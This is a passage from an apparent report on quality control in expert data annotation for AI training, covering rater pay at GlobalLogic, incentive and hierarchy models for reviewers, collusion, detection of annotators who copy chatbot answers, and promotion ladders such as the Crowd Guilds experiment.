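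These projects all made tests. Companies publish far less about how experts review training data, although *MedPRMBench*, the medical project described earlier, used physicians' corrections for both its test and its training data. Developers can rarely afford to review training data as thoroughly as tests, so error rates in training data could well be higher.

### GlobalLogic's raters

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, employs people to rate and edit answers from Google's AI products, including the Gemini chatbot. The Nation reports that there are about 1,400 of these workers. Alphabet Workers Union's 2025 *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* reports about 1,800, in two tiers called generalist raters and super raters.

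The letter includes results from a survey the workers ran. Generalists who had not been promoted earned an average of $17.47 an hour, and super raters $21.85. But two super raters' pay could differ by $10 an hour. Some hired in 2023 had started on $28 to $32, while GlobalLogic later brought in others through staffing firms at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. About 70% of those who answered the question said they had received no raise on promotion, and the union says people turned down reviewer and "pod lead" roles for this reason. The union was collecting evidence for a pay claim, so it is not a neutral source, but the pay figures are specific enough for GlobalLogic to dispute.

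Raters often review answers on subjects they don't know. GlobalLogic used to let them skip questions that needed specialist knowledge, but Android Authority reported that it later required them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. One rater who worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer told a reporter that she imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading what she was editing, according to Futurism. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found that 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

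A rater without medical training can judge whether an answer is clear and addresses the question. But if she finds no medical error, that is very weak evidence that the answer has none. Noting that she lacks expertise helps only if someone then sends the item to a doctor, or at least leaves her accuracy rating out of the total.

It is also unclear how Google uses the ratings. According to Futurism, the company told The Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. In its letter, the union calls the work essential to the accuracy and safety of Google's AI. Both could be true, because a company can use ratings to decide which version of a model to release without training on them.

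### Whether discussion finds the better answer

The press has also reported "consensus meetings" at GlobalLogic, in which raters who disagree have to settle on one answer. Whether such meetings improve the data depends on why raters change their answers.

Experiments outside data work support both the hopeful and the sceptical view. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave university students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups that discussed it. Anderson and Kilduff (2009) studied groups of students solving mathematics problems and found that 94% of the final answers were the first anyone suggested. This suggests that the groups seldom compared several answers, though the first suggestion may often have been right. People with dominant personalities gained more influence, although they were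 no better at mathematics than the others.

The difference probably depends largely on whether a person who is right can prove it. Most people can see that the solution to the card puzzle works once someone explains it, and anyone can check the sum in the protein question. A super rater who thinks one answer has a better tone than another can't prove it in the same way, so confidence or persistence may decide the matter. Job security could also matter, since a contractor whose contract is about to end might well give way to a permanent colleague.

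In the example of 1,000 questions, one of the two people was right in 380 of the disputes. If the vendor always kept the author's answer, it would be right in 240 of them. If discussion led to the right answer 80% of the time, it would be right in 304. But if the more forceful person always won, and forcefulness had nothing to do with being right, it would be right in only 190, fewer than with no discussion. A discussion is worth holding only if it favours the right person at least 63% of the time.

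Vendors can make a correct final answer more likely by having both experts write down an answer and a reason before they talk, and by saving these. Zhai and colleagues similarly had two teams propose repairs separately. The vendor needs the original answers to notice when the final answers nearly always match those of the same few people. It can then ask an outsider to solve a sample of the disputed items.

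### Mistakes and professional disagreement

An expert who made a mistake will usually withdraw the answer after seeing the evidence, as some of the specialists did in *GPQA*. A professional disagreement remains even when both people have the same facts and have checked each other's reasoning.

In Anna's question, the $250,000 limit and the August 2027 deadline are matters of law, and an accountant who gets either wrong has made a mistake. Whether she should sell in October 2026 or January 2027 is a matter of judgement. One accountant might prefer October because it leaves more time before the deadline if a sale falls through, while another might prefer January because Anna expects a lower income in 2027. If the memo doesn't give her expected income, the accountants may also disagree only because they have assumed different figures, which adding the figure to the memo would fix.

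The protein question could lead to such a dispute. Different molecules can have the same mass, so a specialist might accept the arithmetic but object that a mass of 1,501 daltons doesn't prove the lipid is cardiolipin. The author could reword the question to ask for the most likely lipid.

The balance between mistakes and disagreements varies by subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, about 60% of the answers were valid, 37% were wrong and 4% were uncertain. In engineering and the humanities, between two thirds and three quarters were uncertain. This doesn't mean that experts in those subjects disagree about most things, because the team attempted repairs only in subjects where it thought people could check the result objectively, and it put difficult cases from other subjects in the uncertain group. But physics also had a high share of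 uncertain answers, even though the team considered it checkable.

### One answer or several

When experts genuinely disagree, a vendor can keep all their answers or make them choose one. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, favour designs that capture disagreement. They propose a method for dividing a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. According to DIGIT, the paper behind their article rejects the assumption that every item has one right label, particularly in areas such as ethics and online safety. If a vendor deletes the minority's answer, the developer can't find out later that it was right, or that 40% of doctors would have given it.

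The practical objection is cost. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on an item. Three of them will all give the same answer 37% of the time, so a disputed item will often look settled if the panel is small. Ten will all agree only 3% of the time, but for a *GDPval* comparison that takes an hour, ten graders at Mercor's average rate cost $950. A vendor can reduce the bill by asking two people first and adding more only when they disagree, though it will miss some disputes because the first two happened to agree.

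Keeping every answer also preserves mistakes. If one accountant in ten forgets the deadline, a dataset that records "90% mention it, 10% don't" makes a legal error look like a difference of opinion. This is an argument for correcting mistakes before counting opinions, and for keeping the experts' reasons as well as their answers, so that a reader can tell an accountant who forgot the deadline from one who thought it irrelevant.

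People who want a single answer argue that a test needs an answer key and that clients expect advice. Anna has to choose a date, and an AI agent doesn't help her much if it only tells her that accountants disagree. Contradictory examples may also make a model inconsistent, as with the scratches on cars.

A professional or a model can recommend one option and still say that another is reasonable. A rubric can require the $250,000 limit and the August 2027 deadline, and accept a recommendation of either date if the memo gives a sound reason for it. Three graders can then check the law separately from the recommendation, and their disagreements about the date no longer affect the score.

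A test maker can drop disputed questions, which makes scores easier to trust but leaves out many cases where professionals need judgement. Zhai and colleagues instead kept their 689 uncertain questions as a separate group and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

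## Incentives for reviewers and who checks them

When a second accountant approves the memo for Anna, the vendor has to trust that the accountant read it. It can pay a third person to check, but then it has to trust that person too. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches into structured workflows, a vendor put every annotation through at least three independent review stages. Extra stages may catch more mistakes, but nobody checks the last reviewer.

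The chain of reviewers has to end with someone who wants right answers for their own sake, usually the client or the vendor's senior staff. Such people are scarce. Mercor, for example, has a few hundred employees and 30,000 active contractors, so its employees can keep the contractors careful only if a few checks at the top affect everyone below.

### Checks by one supervisor

De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues proved in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2017) that, under certain conditions, a few checks can be enough to keep workers' error rates low. In their model, each worker answers k questions that have right answers and decides how careful to be. Keeping the chance of a wrong answer down to e takes effort f(e) per question, and each further cut in errors takes more effort than the last. The vendor wants every worker's error rate below a threshold ε, and imposes a penalty C when a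 check finds a wrong answer.

In a flat team, one supervisor does all the checking. She checks each worker with probability p, and looks at one of that worker's answers. The worker's total cost is the effort plus the expected penalty:

L(e) = k f(e) + e p C

A worker who wants to keep this cost down will take more care until the extra effort costs as much as the penalties it avoids. The resulting error rate is below the threshold if

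p > −f′(ε)k / C

Here f′(ε) is the slope of the effort function at the threshold. It is negative because effort falls as the permitted error rate rises, which makes the right-hand side positive. The supervisor has to check a fixed share of the workforce, so her load doubles when the workforce doubles.

### Checks in a tree

De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this by arranging people in a tree. The supervisor has k workers under her, each of them has k more, and so on down. Each worker shares one question with the person directly above, who also answers it. If their answers differ, the worker receives the penalty C. Nobody knows which question is shared.

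The person above can also be wrong, which makes the comparison less reliable and the necessary penalty larger:

C ≥ f′(ε)k / (2ε − 1)

The top and bottom of this fraction are both negative, so the fraction is positive. As ε approaches 50%, the penalty grows without limit, because a superior who guesses at yes-or-no questions provides no information. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* proves that if the condition holds, careful work is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour alone.

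Suppose that f(e) = 0.01/e, that ε is 5% and that each person answers ten questions. At the threshold, each question takes 0.2 units of effort, so the batch takes 2. The slope of f there is −4, so the penalty must be at least 4 × 10 / 0.9, or 44.4 units.

The penalty is 22 times the effort because one hidden question rarely exposes a small lapse. A worker who lets her error rate rise from 5% to 6% saves about 0.33 units of effort over the batch. Her chance of a penalty rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but with a penalty of 44.4 units, that adds 0.40 units to her expected loss, which is more than she saves. If the penalty were 30 units, she would gain from the lapse.

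A tree with ten people under each person and three levels of workers has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 workers.

| Workers | People the supervisor checks, flat team | People the supervisor checks, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,110 | 999 | 10 |
| 11,110 | 9,999 | 10 |

The tree shifts checking to the workers without reducing the total amount. In the middle row, each of the 1,110 workers has one answer checked, which is slightly more checking than in the flat team, but other workers do nearly all of it. The thousand people at the bottom answer 10,000 questions, and those above them answer 1,110 of these again, which adds about 11% to the work. Workers lower in the tree also stay careful. With the penalty at 44.4, the ten workers at the top do best with an error rate of about 4.7%, and everyone below them does best with a rate just under 5%.

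The shared question has to stay hidden. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic theories of management, describes a related result by Calvo and Wellisz. If workers know exactly when someone is watching, they work only then, and the time the owner has for supervision limits the firm's size. Unannounced checks remove that limit.

### Why reviewers must know their level

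The easiest way to review is to accept everything. Suppose the 1,110 people in the tree are reviewers who haven't been told their level, and that all of them do this. One reviewer wonders whether to start reading the memos. If she keeps accepting everything, she risks a penalty only if the person above her is the supervisor. The chance of that is 10 in 1,110, so she expects to lose at most 0.4 units. If she correctly rejects the memo she shares with the person above her, she will almost certainly contradict someone who accepted it unread, and she expects to lose about 44 units.

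Careless work is also an equilibrium, because when everyone is careless, nobody has a reason to start being careful. Telling people their level removes this equilibrium. The ten at the top know that the supervisor reads carefully, so they read carefully. The next hundred know this about the ten, and the thousand below them know it about the hundred, so they read carefully too. People don't need to know who is above them, and it is safer if they don't, because if they did, they could agree on answers with those reviewers in private.

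Job titles such as "reviewer" and "auditor" already tell people roughly what level they are at. But the argument also depends on everyone believing that the supervisor does her ten checks, because it starts from the top. Reviewers who suspect that senior staff are too busy to read anything are in much the same position as reviewers who don't know their level.

### What the model assumes

De Alfaro and colleagues limit the model to questions with objective answers. It therefore covers Anna's deadline but not her choice of when to sell. On that choice, the easiest way for a reviewer to avoid a penalty is to guess what the person above them will say.

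In their version for numerical grades, the penalty grows with the square of the gap between a worker's grade and her superior's. If the superior always gives half a point too much, the worker reduces her own penalty by doing the same. The proof therefore assumes that such biases average out to zero. A misreading that a team leader has taught to everyone doesn't average out, and a tree of comparisons would reward it.

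Workers also differ in skill. In the example, a worker who needs twice as much effort for the same accuracy would settle for an error rate of about 7%, which misses the threshold despite the penalty. The model still works for capable workers if the workforce is good enough on average, but the vendor has to train or replace the others.

The penalty is the hardest part to apply. If a contractor values the effort for a batch at $200, one wrong answer on the shared question has to cost them about $4,440. No vendor can collect that; it can only withhold pay or stop offering work, so the contractor must have $4,440 of pay or future earnings to lose. The vendor in *StarFlow* paid above the market rate to keep skilled people, which also gave them more to lose. The threat of removal is very weak on a project as short as Katya's.

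Penalties also fall on careful workers. If a worker and her superior are each wrong 5% of the time, their answers differ on 9.5% of shared questions. The worker then expects to lose 4.2 units per batch, twice the value of her effort, and half of that loss comes from the superior's mistakes. She won't take the job unless the pay covers the loss. A vendor could compare all ten answers and charge 4.4 units per mistake, but it would then pay for all the work twice.

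Finally, the workers in the model care only about effort and penalties. But one contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the AI models, and at other times chose at random.

### Loss of control in deep hierarchies

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that deep hierarchies also fail because some of an instruction gets lost or changed each time it passes from one level to the next. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, until it had become a recognisable cat.

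An instruction may go from the client to a project lead, a team leader, a reviewer and then an annotator. If 95% of the meaning is kept at each of these four handovers, the annotator receives about 81% of what the client meant. In general, if a fraction p is kept at each handover, pⁿ remains after n handovers.

A vendor can remove levels of management by giving each leader more people, but each person then gets less attention. With 1,000 annotators, teams of ten require three handovers and teams of about 32 require two. If each handover preserves 95% of the meaning, 86% remains with the smaller teams and 90% with the larger ones. But if the busier leaders preserve only 90% at each handover, 81% remains with the larger teams, which is less than with the smaller ones.

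As Mookherjee points out, Williamson assumed these losses and did not explain them, and Calvo and Wellisz found that incentives alone need not weaken with depth. Both results can be true of data work. In the tree of de Alfaro and colleagues, everyone can work out the right answer independently, so no instructions have to be passed down from the top. Any accountant can look up a tax deadline, for example. But a client's preference for short memos has to be passed down, and a diligent reviewer who heard about it fourth-hand can still enforce the wrong rule. Written guidelines that everyone reads directly shorten the chain, as does a client who samples work from the bottom level, which the researchers in *Safe RLHF* did.

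### When the reviewer protects the annotator

A hierarchy of reviewers also fails if a reviewer colludes with the person they review. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) analyses an owner, a supervisor and a worker who makes parts. The supervisor inspects a sample of the parts and reports how many are faulty, and the owner has to rely on that report alone.

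If the supervisor and the worker have no private dealings, the owner can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which gives them no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, both gain from a favorable report because they can share the extra money. In this example, the owner would then do better not to hire a supervisor at all.

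The reward is seldom cash, because cash is too easy to trace. Tirole's examples include workers who don't strike or complain about their foreman because he protects them. A reviewer who passes memos instead of returning them can likewise expect fewer arguments. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a bargain made in advance, in which the worker rewards the supervisor for not checking at all.

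*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, describes a similar problem on Mechanical Turk. The researchers required an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, but several of the busiest workers still labelled posts without reading them. The researchers explain that these workers had high ratings because many customers approve bad work for fear that workers will retaliate on sites where they review customers. Without any open agreement, the worker gets an approval, the customer avoids a bad review, and the next customer sees a misleading record.

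The researchers removed the suspected workers' labels and had the posts labelled again. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one affected batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other. Part of that rise was automatic, because they had removed the people who disagreed most. They later admitted only workers with a good record in the project itself, a record that no outside customer could inflate.

Tirole expects organisations to protect themselves by keeping such relationships short and by using outsiders. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how to find false medical statements made by AI, took its first annotators from employees and collaborators. To settle disagreements, it recruited people separately through the online platform Prolific, though the researchers could not completely rule out overlap between the two groups. The drawback of rotation is that a reviewer who sees an annotator's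 work only once can't coach that person.

The owner can also discourage collusion by paying reviewers to report faults. If a rejected memo costs an annotator $100 and the reviewer earns nothing for rejecting it, the annotator could offer the reviewer up to $100 to approve it. Paying the reviewer $100 for each fault reported removes the temptation. Smaller bonuses for annotators also help, because annotators then lose less when a memo is rejected.

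But in Tirole's 1986 model, as Mookherjee explains it, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. A reviewer who reports that the memo omits the five-year rule can cite the law, and anyone can check. Nobody can check a report that the tone is cold in the same way, and rewarding such reports would produce many of them. Paying reviewers for the faults they report is therefore safest when a third person can verify each one.

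### What each pay rule rewards

Suppose a careful review of a memo takes an hour, ten in every hundred memos contain a serious mistake, and a careful reviewer finds eight of those ten. The vendor wants a careful reviewer to earn Mercor's average of $95 an hour.

A reviewer who is paid $95 per memo and skims each one for three minutes would earn $1,900 an hour, and their records would look excellent until someone found the mistakes.

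If reviewers are paid per correction, eight corrections have to cover the pay for 100 hours, so each must earn about $1,190. A needless change then earns a reviewer more than twelve hours of honest reading would. In the earlier model of review errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes and spoils 2% of good memos can bring the error rate down to 3.2% at best. If the pay rule leads the same reviewer to spoil 5% of good memos, the lowest achievable error rate rises to 7.7%. Even if the rule also raises the share of mistakes caught to 80%, the lowest rate is still 5.9%.

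Hourly pay removes both temptations, which is why Argonaut used it for its reviewers, but careful and careless reviewers earn the same. Paying by the hour also gives the vendor a reason to set quotas. A quota of four memos an hour in effect restores payment per item and leaves reviewers 15 minutes for a job that needs 60.

Paying reviewers for audited accuracy comes closest to rewarding what the vendor wants. An auditor rechecks some of a reviewer's decisions, and the reviewer earns more when the auditor finds them correct. This gives the reviewer a reason to match the auditor's judgments, even the mistaken ones.

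| Reviewer's pay depends on | Easiest way to earn more | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | Accept without reading | Mistakes get through |
| Corrections made | Change things that were right | New mistakes |
| Hours worked | Work slowly | High cost, then quotas |
| Audited accuracy | Copy the auditor's views | Shared mistakes |

A vendor can limit the damage by combining pay rules, such as an hourly wage that doesn't depend on the verdict and a bonus for decisions that a recheck confirms. CHAI combined pay for finding mistakes with appeals and spot checks. No published experiment described here compares these rules among reviewers, so the table is based on reasoning about incentives.

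### Quotas, careless approval and needless changes

Evidence about time limits comes mostly from annotators and raters. Stackhouse, who rated Google's chatbot for the vendor Appen, told Fortune (2023) that software flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. In their 2025 survey report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity list time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the ways American data workers lack control over their work. Managers more than halved the retail expert's target time for writing items, and reviewers on the same project probably had less time too.

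Careless approval is better documented. One translator in Google's experiment left most of the planted false marks in place. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contractors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT to a Scale AI project that supplied training data for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. In many cases Scale still paid them. Either nobody reviewed those submissions before payment, or the reviewers let them through.

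Reviewers may also agree too readily with suggested answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave 410 annotators questions with several plausible answers, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and annotators adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. This doesn't mean the labels got worse, since the questions had no single right answer. The annotators were labelling, not reviewing, but a reviewer who sees the annotator's answer first is in a similar position.

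The clearest evidence of needless changes still comes from the surgical study, where one company's reviewers edited many images but removed almost no severe errors. Some of those edits may have improved the outlines slightly. The study didn't report how the companies paid their reviewers, so it can't show whether pay was the cause.

### Undisclosed use of AI

An annotator who pastes a task into a chatbot saves nearly all the effort of doing it. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that vendors often dismiss people for this. One said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught", which gives no rate and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarising task.

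The tree assumes that an annotator and the person above them make mistakes independently. If both copy from the same chatbot, their answers match even when they are wrong, and neither is penalized. Voting and agreement scores fail for the same reason.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and work submitted very quickly. Their instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, which is good advice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 annotators use AI for everything, and that reviewers recognise 80% of AI-written items but wrongly suspect 5% of human ones.

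| Rule for accusing someone | AI users accused | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious item out of one | 40 of 50 | about 48 of 950 |
| At least three out of five | about 47 of 50 | about 1 of 950 |

The second rule works this well only if the false alarms are independent. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will look suspicious every time, so checking more items won't protect them.

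Writing style can't show whether an annotator used a chatbot when the answer is a multiple-choice label. Zhang and colleagues have the customer also collect a chatbot's answers and measure what each annotator adds to them. Suppose a chatbot has labelled a set of comments "toxic", and careful people would call 30% of them harmless. Two careful annotators, each right 90% of the time, give the same label to 82% of the comments. If the customer compares one person's label on one comment with the other's label on a different comment, they match only 55% of the time. The 27-point gap comes from what the two people noticed in the comments. An annotator who copies the chatbot always answers "toxic" and matches a careful colleague 66% of the time in both comparisons, so the gap is zero and so is the annotator's score.

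Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five common language models, then simulated cheating. The method worked well against people who copy some of the chatbot's answers and do the rest honestly. It may miss someone who works out an answer and then combines it strategically with the chatbot's, though few people who want to save effort would do this. The method also relies on people adding information beyond the chatbot's answers, so if the chatbot is right about nearly every item, careful annotators will score close to zero too.

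### Remedies and their costs

Most of these failures call for a specific check.

| Failure | Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting without reading | Planted errors | Reviewers may recognise them |
| Needless changes | Planted items that are already right | Says little about matters of taste |
| Favouring an annotator | Blind duplicates from a separate group | Two careless people also agree |
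| Copying the auditor | Random audits by the client | The client's time |
| Copying a chatbot | Comparison with a chatbot's answers | Weaker as models improve |
| Unfair penalties | Appeals | A third person's time |

Planted errors, also called seeded errors, are much better than random audits at catching reviewers who don't read the work. A reviewer who skims a memo saves about $90 of effort. If 10% of memos are wrong and auditors recheck a random 5% of accepted memos, a reviewer who accepts a memo unread has only a 0.5% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to exceed $18,000 to deter skimming. If the vendor plants an obvious error in 5% of memos, the chance rises to 5% and the penalty can be $1,800, which a reviewer with steady work might really lose.

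The vendor can also wait for a pattern of missed errors before removing a reviewer, as with suspected AI use. Suppose it removes anyone who misses at least six of ten planted errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes has about a 0.6% chance of removal, and one who catches 20% has about a 97% chance. If one memo in 20 contains a planted error, the test takes 200 memos, or five weeks of full-time reviewing. Many projects are over by then, so the vendor would have to carry each reviewer's record from one project to the next.

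Someone has to write the errors and keep them secret. De Alfaro and colleagues warn that workers can identify known-answer tasks by comparing lists, and then work carefully only on those. The OpenAI contractors already discuss suspicious items in shared Slack channels, so a vendor should expect people to notice if the same strange memo keeps appearing.

Blind duplicates are harder to recognise because they are ordinary work. Two reviewers get the same memo, and neither sees the other's decision. But two reviewers who accept everything will agree perfectly, so at least some of the duplicates have to go to someone the vendor trusts. *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset about companies' statements on modern slavery, used two of these methods. Pairs of annotators labelled some of the statements independently, and the project also drew random samples at various stages to check reliability.

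Audits of ordinary items are still useful for estimating how many mistakes remain, which planted errors can't do. Audits protect best against shared mistakes when the auditor comes from outside the chain of instruction and nobody knows which items will be in the sample.

Appeals protect careful workers from careless superiors. In the tree with 1,110 workers, about 105 would face a penalty in each round, roughly half of them because the person above them was wrong. If appeals always reversed these mistaken penalties, a careful worker's expected loss would fall from 4.2 units to 2.1. She would also have slightly more reason to be careful, because the penalty would depend more on her own accuracy.

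This conflicts with the secrecy that vendors want in cases of suspected AI use. The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to tell contractors what made them suspect AI use, since that would help others hide it, but contractors can't respond to evidence they don't know about. As a compromise, a vendor could show the evidence to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's verdict, and let the contractor do a similar task under observation.

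Appeals also bring back the problem that the tree was meant to solve, because the supervisor's workload would again grow with the workforce. If all 105 people appealed to her, she would have more than ten times as many appeals to hear as checks to do. Someone two levels above the worker could hear most appeals instead. A refundable deposit would discourage hopeless appeals, but it would also deter poorly paid annotators who were right.

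## Promotion pathways: how workers become reviewers and leaders

Appeals, spot checks and second reviews need someone who can judge the work. A vendor can hire that person from outside or promote one of its annotators. In *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues called online piecework "largely a dead-end job" and asked what would have to change before people would want their own children to do it.

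Kittur and colleagues proposed a career ladder as part of their answer. A worker might start as an untrusted beginner, then become a trusted worker, an hourly contractor and finally an employee. Trusted workers would write gold tasks, try out new tasks before release, deal with reported problems and manage other people. Platforms would also need credentials that workers could take from one customer to another, and teams in which skilled workers trained beginners. The platform MobileWorks already promoted good workers to management, but the researchers knew of no study that compared different kinds of hierarchy.

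Some workers didn't want a hierarchy. The researchers paid about 100 Mechanical Turk workers, half in India and half in the United States, $2 each to comment on their ideas. One said the lack of hierarchy was among the most satisfying things about the platform, because "Anyone can be their own boss".

### What promotion is for

A vendor can use promotion to choose good reviewers, motivate annotators, or pass skill from experienced people to new ones, but these goals often conflict.

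Suppose the accountant who writes the best tax memos is poor at finding mistakes in other people's. If the vendor wants good reviewers, it should not promote her to reviewer. But her colleagues will see that the best writer wasn't promoted, and may decide that careful work isn't worth the effort.

Motivation also depends on how often reviewer posts open up. Suppose 100 annotators work under 25 reviewers, roughly the proportion in Argonaut, and reviewers stay for two years on average. About 12 posts open each year, so an annotator has a one-in-eight chance of promotion that year. If reviewers stay for four years, they'll probably be better at the job, but the annotator's yearly chance falls to one in sixteen.

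Competition for promotion can stop people from sharing what they know. An accountant who has noticed the August 2027 deadline in Anna's case would normally tell her colleagues, but she has a reason to keep it to herself if they are all competing for one reviewer's post.

Fair selection can get in the way of teaching too. Reviewers are less likely to favour their friends if they don't know whose work they are reading, but then they can't tell when the same person keeps making the same mistake.

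### The crowd guilds experiment

The best experiment on promotion in this kind of work comes from *Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016), a paper by a large group at Stanford University. The researchers borrowed their idea from medieval guilds, whose senior craftsmen decided when an apprentice was good enough to advance, and built an online version on Daemo, an open-source platform for small tasks.

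Everyone in the guild started at Level 1. The software took a random sample of each member's work, removed the name and paid someone exactly one level higher to review it. If nobody held a higher level, someone at the same level reviewed it. Neither the worker nor the reviewer knew who the other was, and workers didn't know which of their tasks would be in the sample.

The reviewer rated the work as below the worker's current level, right for it, good enough for the next level, or good enough for the one after that. The reviewer also suggested an improvement and said whether a customer would accept the work. The software turned the ratings into scores from 1 to 4 and averaged the latest ten. A high enough average moved the worker up one or two levels, and the count then restarted. A worker dropped a level only if about nine in ten reviews gave the lowest rating.

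An average of recent scores lets people recover from a bad start, whereas a rejected task stays on a Mechanical Turk worker's record permanently. Higher levels also came with higher recommended pay for ordinary tasks, so a good annotator could earn more without becoming a manager. To discourage unfair reviewing, the software also sampled reviews for checking, and members of any level could judge them.

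Whiting and colleagues recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk and assigned them at random to the guild or to a comparison group for two weeks. Both groups had a forum and reviewed their colleagues' work. The comparison group had no levels, and its workers never saw the reviews of their own work. The researchers measured each person's true accuracy with gold tasks.

| Measure | Guild | Comparison group |
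|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings and accuracy | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Average rating, out of 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Average length of written feedback | 59 characters | 69 characters |

A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings followed accuracy perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. If ratings and accuracy both roughly follow a bell curve, someone in the top half of the guild's ratings has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. The chance is about 56% in the comparison group, and random selection would give 50%. The guild's ratings are therefore useful, but anyone who relied on them would still promote many of the wrong people.

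They were better than the approval rates available to customers on Mechanical Turk, which did not significantly predict workers' accuracy. This fits the complaint that customers approve bad work to avoid trouble. But across both groups, ratings, approval rates, forum activity and the other factors in the analysis together explained only about 4% of the differences in accuracy.

The guild's advantage over the comparison group is less certain than it looks in the table. The guild's correlation was statistically significant and the comparison group's wasn't, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the guild. The levels add up to 196 people, the discussion of limitations mentions 104, and the average number of tasks per person implies about 174. Depending on the group sizes, a gap this wide would appear by chance 10% to 20%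 of the time.

Whiting and colleagues think reviewers in the guild were stricter because their ratings affected other people's levels. But guild reviewers above Level 1 had already earned a promotion, so they may have been stricter simply because they were better judges than the average person in the comparison group. A third group, made up of promoted reviewers whose ratings had no consequences, would have separated the two explanations.

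The guild also made people more direct with one another. Members would point out, for example, that an answer hadn't mentioned how often the worker used each tool, while people in the comparison group were more hesitant and sympathetic. One guild member complained that reviewers were "overly judgmental in order to show that they deserve to be in Level 2". If that is true, the wish to look worthy of promotion was distorting the reviews that decided promotions. The guild's lower average rating fits this complaint, but it also fits the researchers' view that ratings elsewhere were too generous.

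### Why two weeks was short

At the end of the experiment, 151 members were at Level 1, 30 at Level 2, 13 at Level 3 and 2 at Level 4. By default, members received one review for every ten tasks, paid for by a 10% charge on earnings. At that rate, a member who did the average 87 tasks would receive fewer than nine reviews, short of the ten that make up a full average. Many people may have stayed at Level 1 because they had done too few tasks rather than because their work was poor.

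The same rule would be too slow for long expert tasks. An accountant who wrote one memo a day would need 100 working days to collect ten reviews. Even if the vendor reviewed every memo, she would need two weeks, which is longer than Katya's project at Mercor lasted. On short projects, promotion ladders and the tests with planted errors work only if workers' records carry over from one project to the next.

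The researchers paid people to take part, so the experiment can't show whether workers would choose to join a guild. One guild covered every type of task in the experiment, but Whiting and colleagues expect separate guilds would form around different kinds of expertise, because reviewers can't know every subject. They also warn that, over time, the highest levels could become a closed group that protects itself. The researchers tested whether ratings identified accurate workers, but not whether those workers became good reviewers.

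### Whether the best annotator makes the best reviewer

There are good reasons to choose reviewers from among the best annotators. A reviewer who can't do a task can't check an answer by redoing it, and annotators may accept criticism more readily from someone whose work they respect. Whiting and colleagues cite research in which people trusted information more when its source had experience and authority.

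Writing and reviewing require partly different abilities. A writer needs to avoid mistakes, while a reviewer needs to notice other people's mistakes and leave good work alone. In Google's experiment with planted false marks, one professional translator reviewed far worse than the others typically did. The experiment didn't test whether that reviewer was also a bad annotator, so it can't show how closely the two abilities are related.

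This example shows what a vendor loses if they don't go together. Two accountants want the same reviewer post, and the vendor has 1,000 memos to review, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Better writer | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own memos that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Other people's mistakes caught | 50% | 80% |
| Good memos spoiled | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong memos left after review | 77 | 29 |

If a vendor promotes workers based on annotation accuracy, it promotes the better writer and delivers 48 more wrong memos. It also takes its most accurate writer away from writing.

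The vendor could test each candidate on 20 memos with planted mistakes and 20 sound ones. If it requires candidates to find at least 14 of the mistakes, the better judge has a 91% chance of passing and the better writer 6%. The sound memos would reveal whether a candidate rewrites everything, but 20 are too few to distinguish someone who spoils 1% of good memos from someone who spoils 3%.

At an hour per memo and $95 an hour, testing both candidates costs $7,600, or about $158 for each of the 48 mistakes avoided. That is far less than the $2,262 per mistake that review itself cost in the earlier example. But the 48 mistakes are spread over 1,000 memos, which take one reviewer 25 weeks to read. On a two-week project, the reviewer would read far fewer memos, and the same test would cost about $2,000 per mistake avoided.

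Most documented promotion rules, including Argonaut's ranking and CHAI's accuracy threshold, rely mainly on the candidate's own work. CHAI's rule is probably the better test of reviewing ability, because its annotators' job was to find mistakes in a language model's descriptions, which is close to reviewing.

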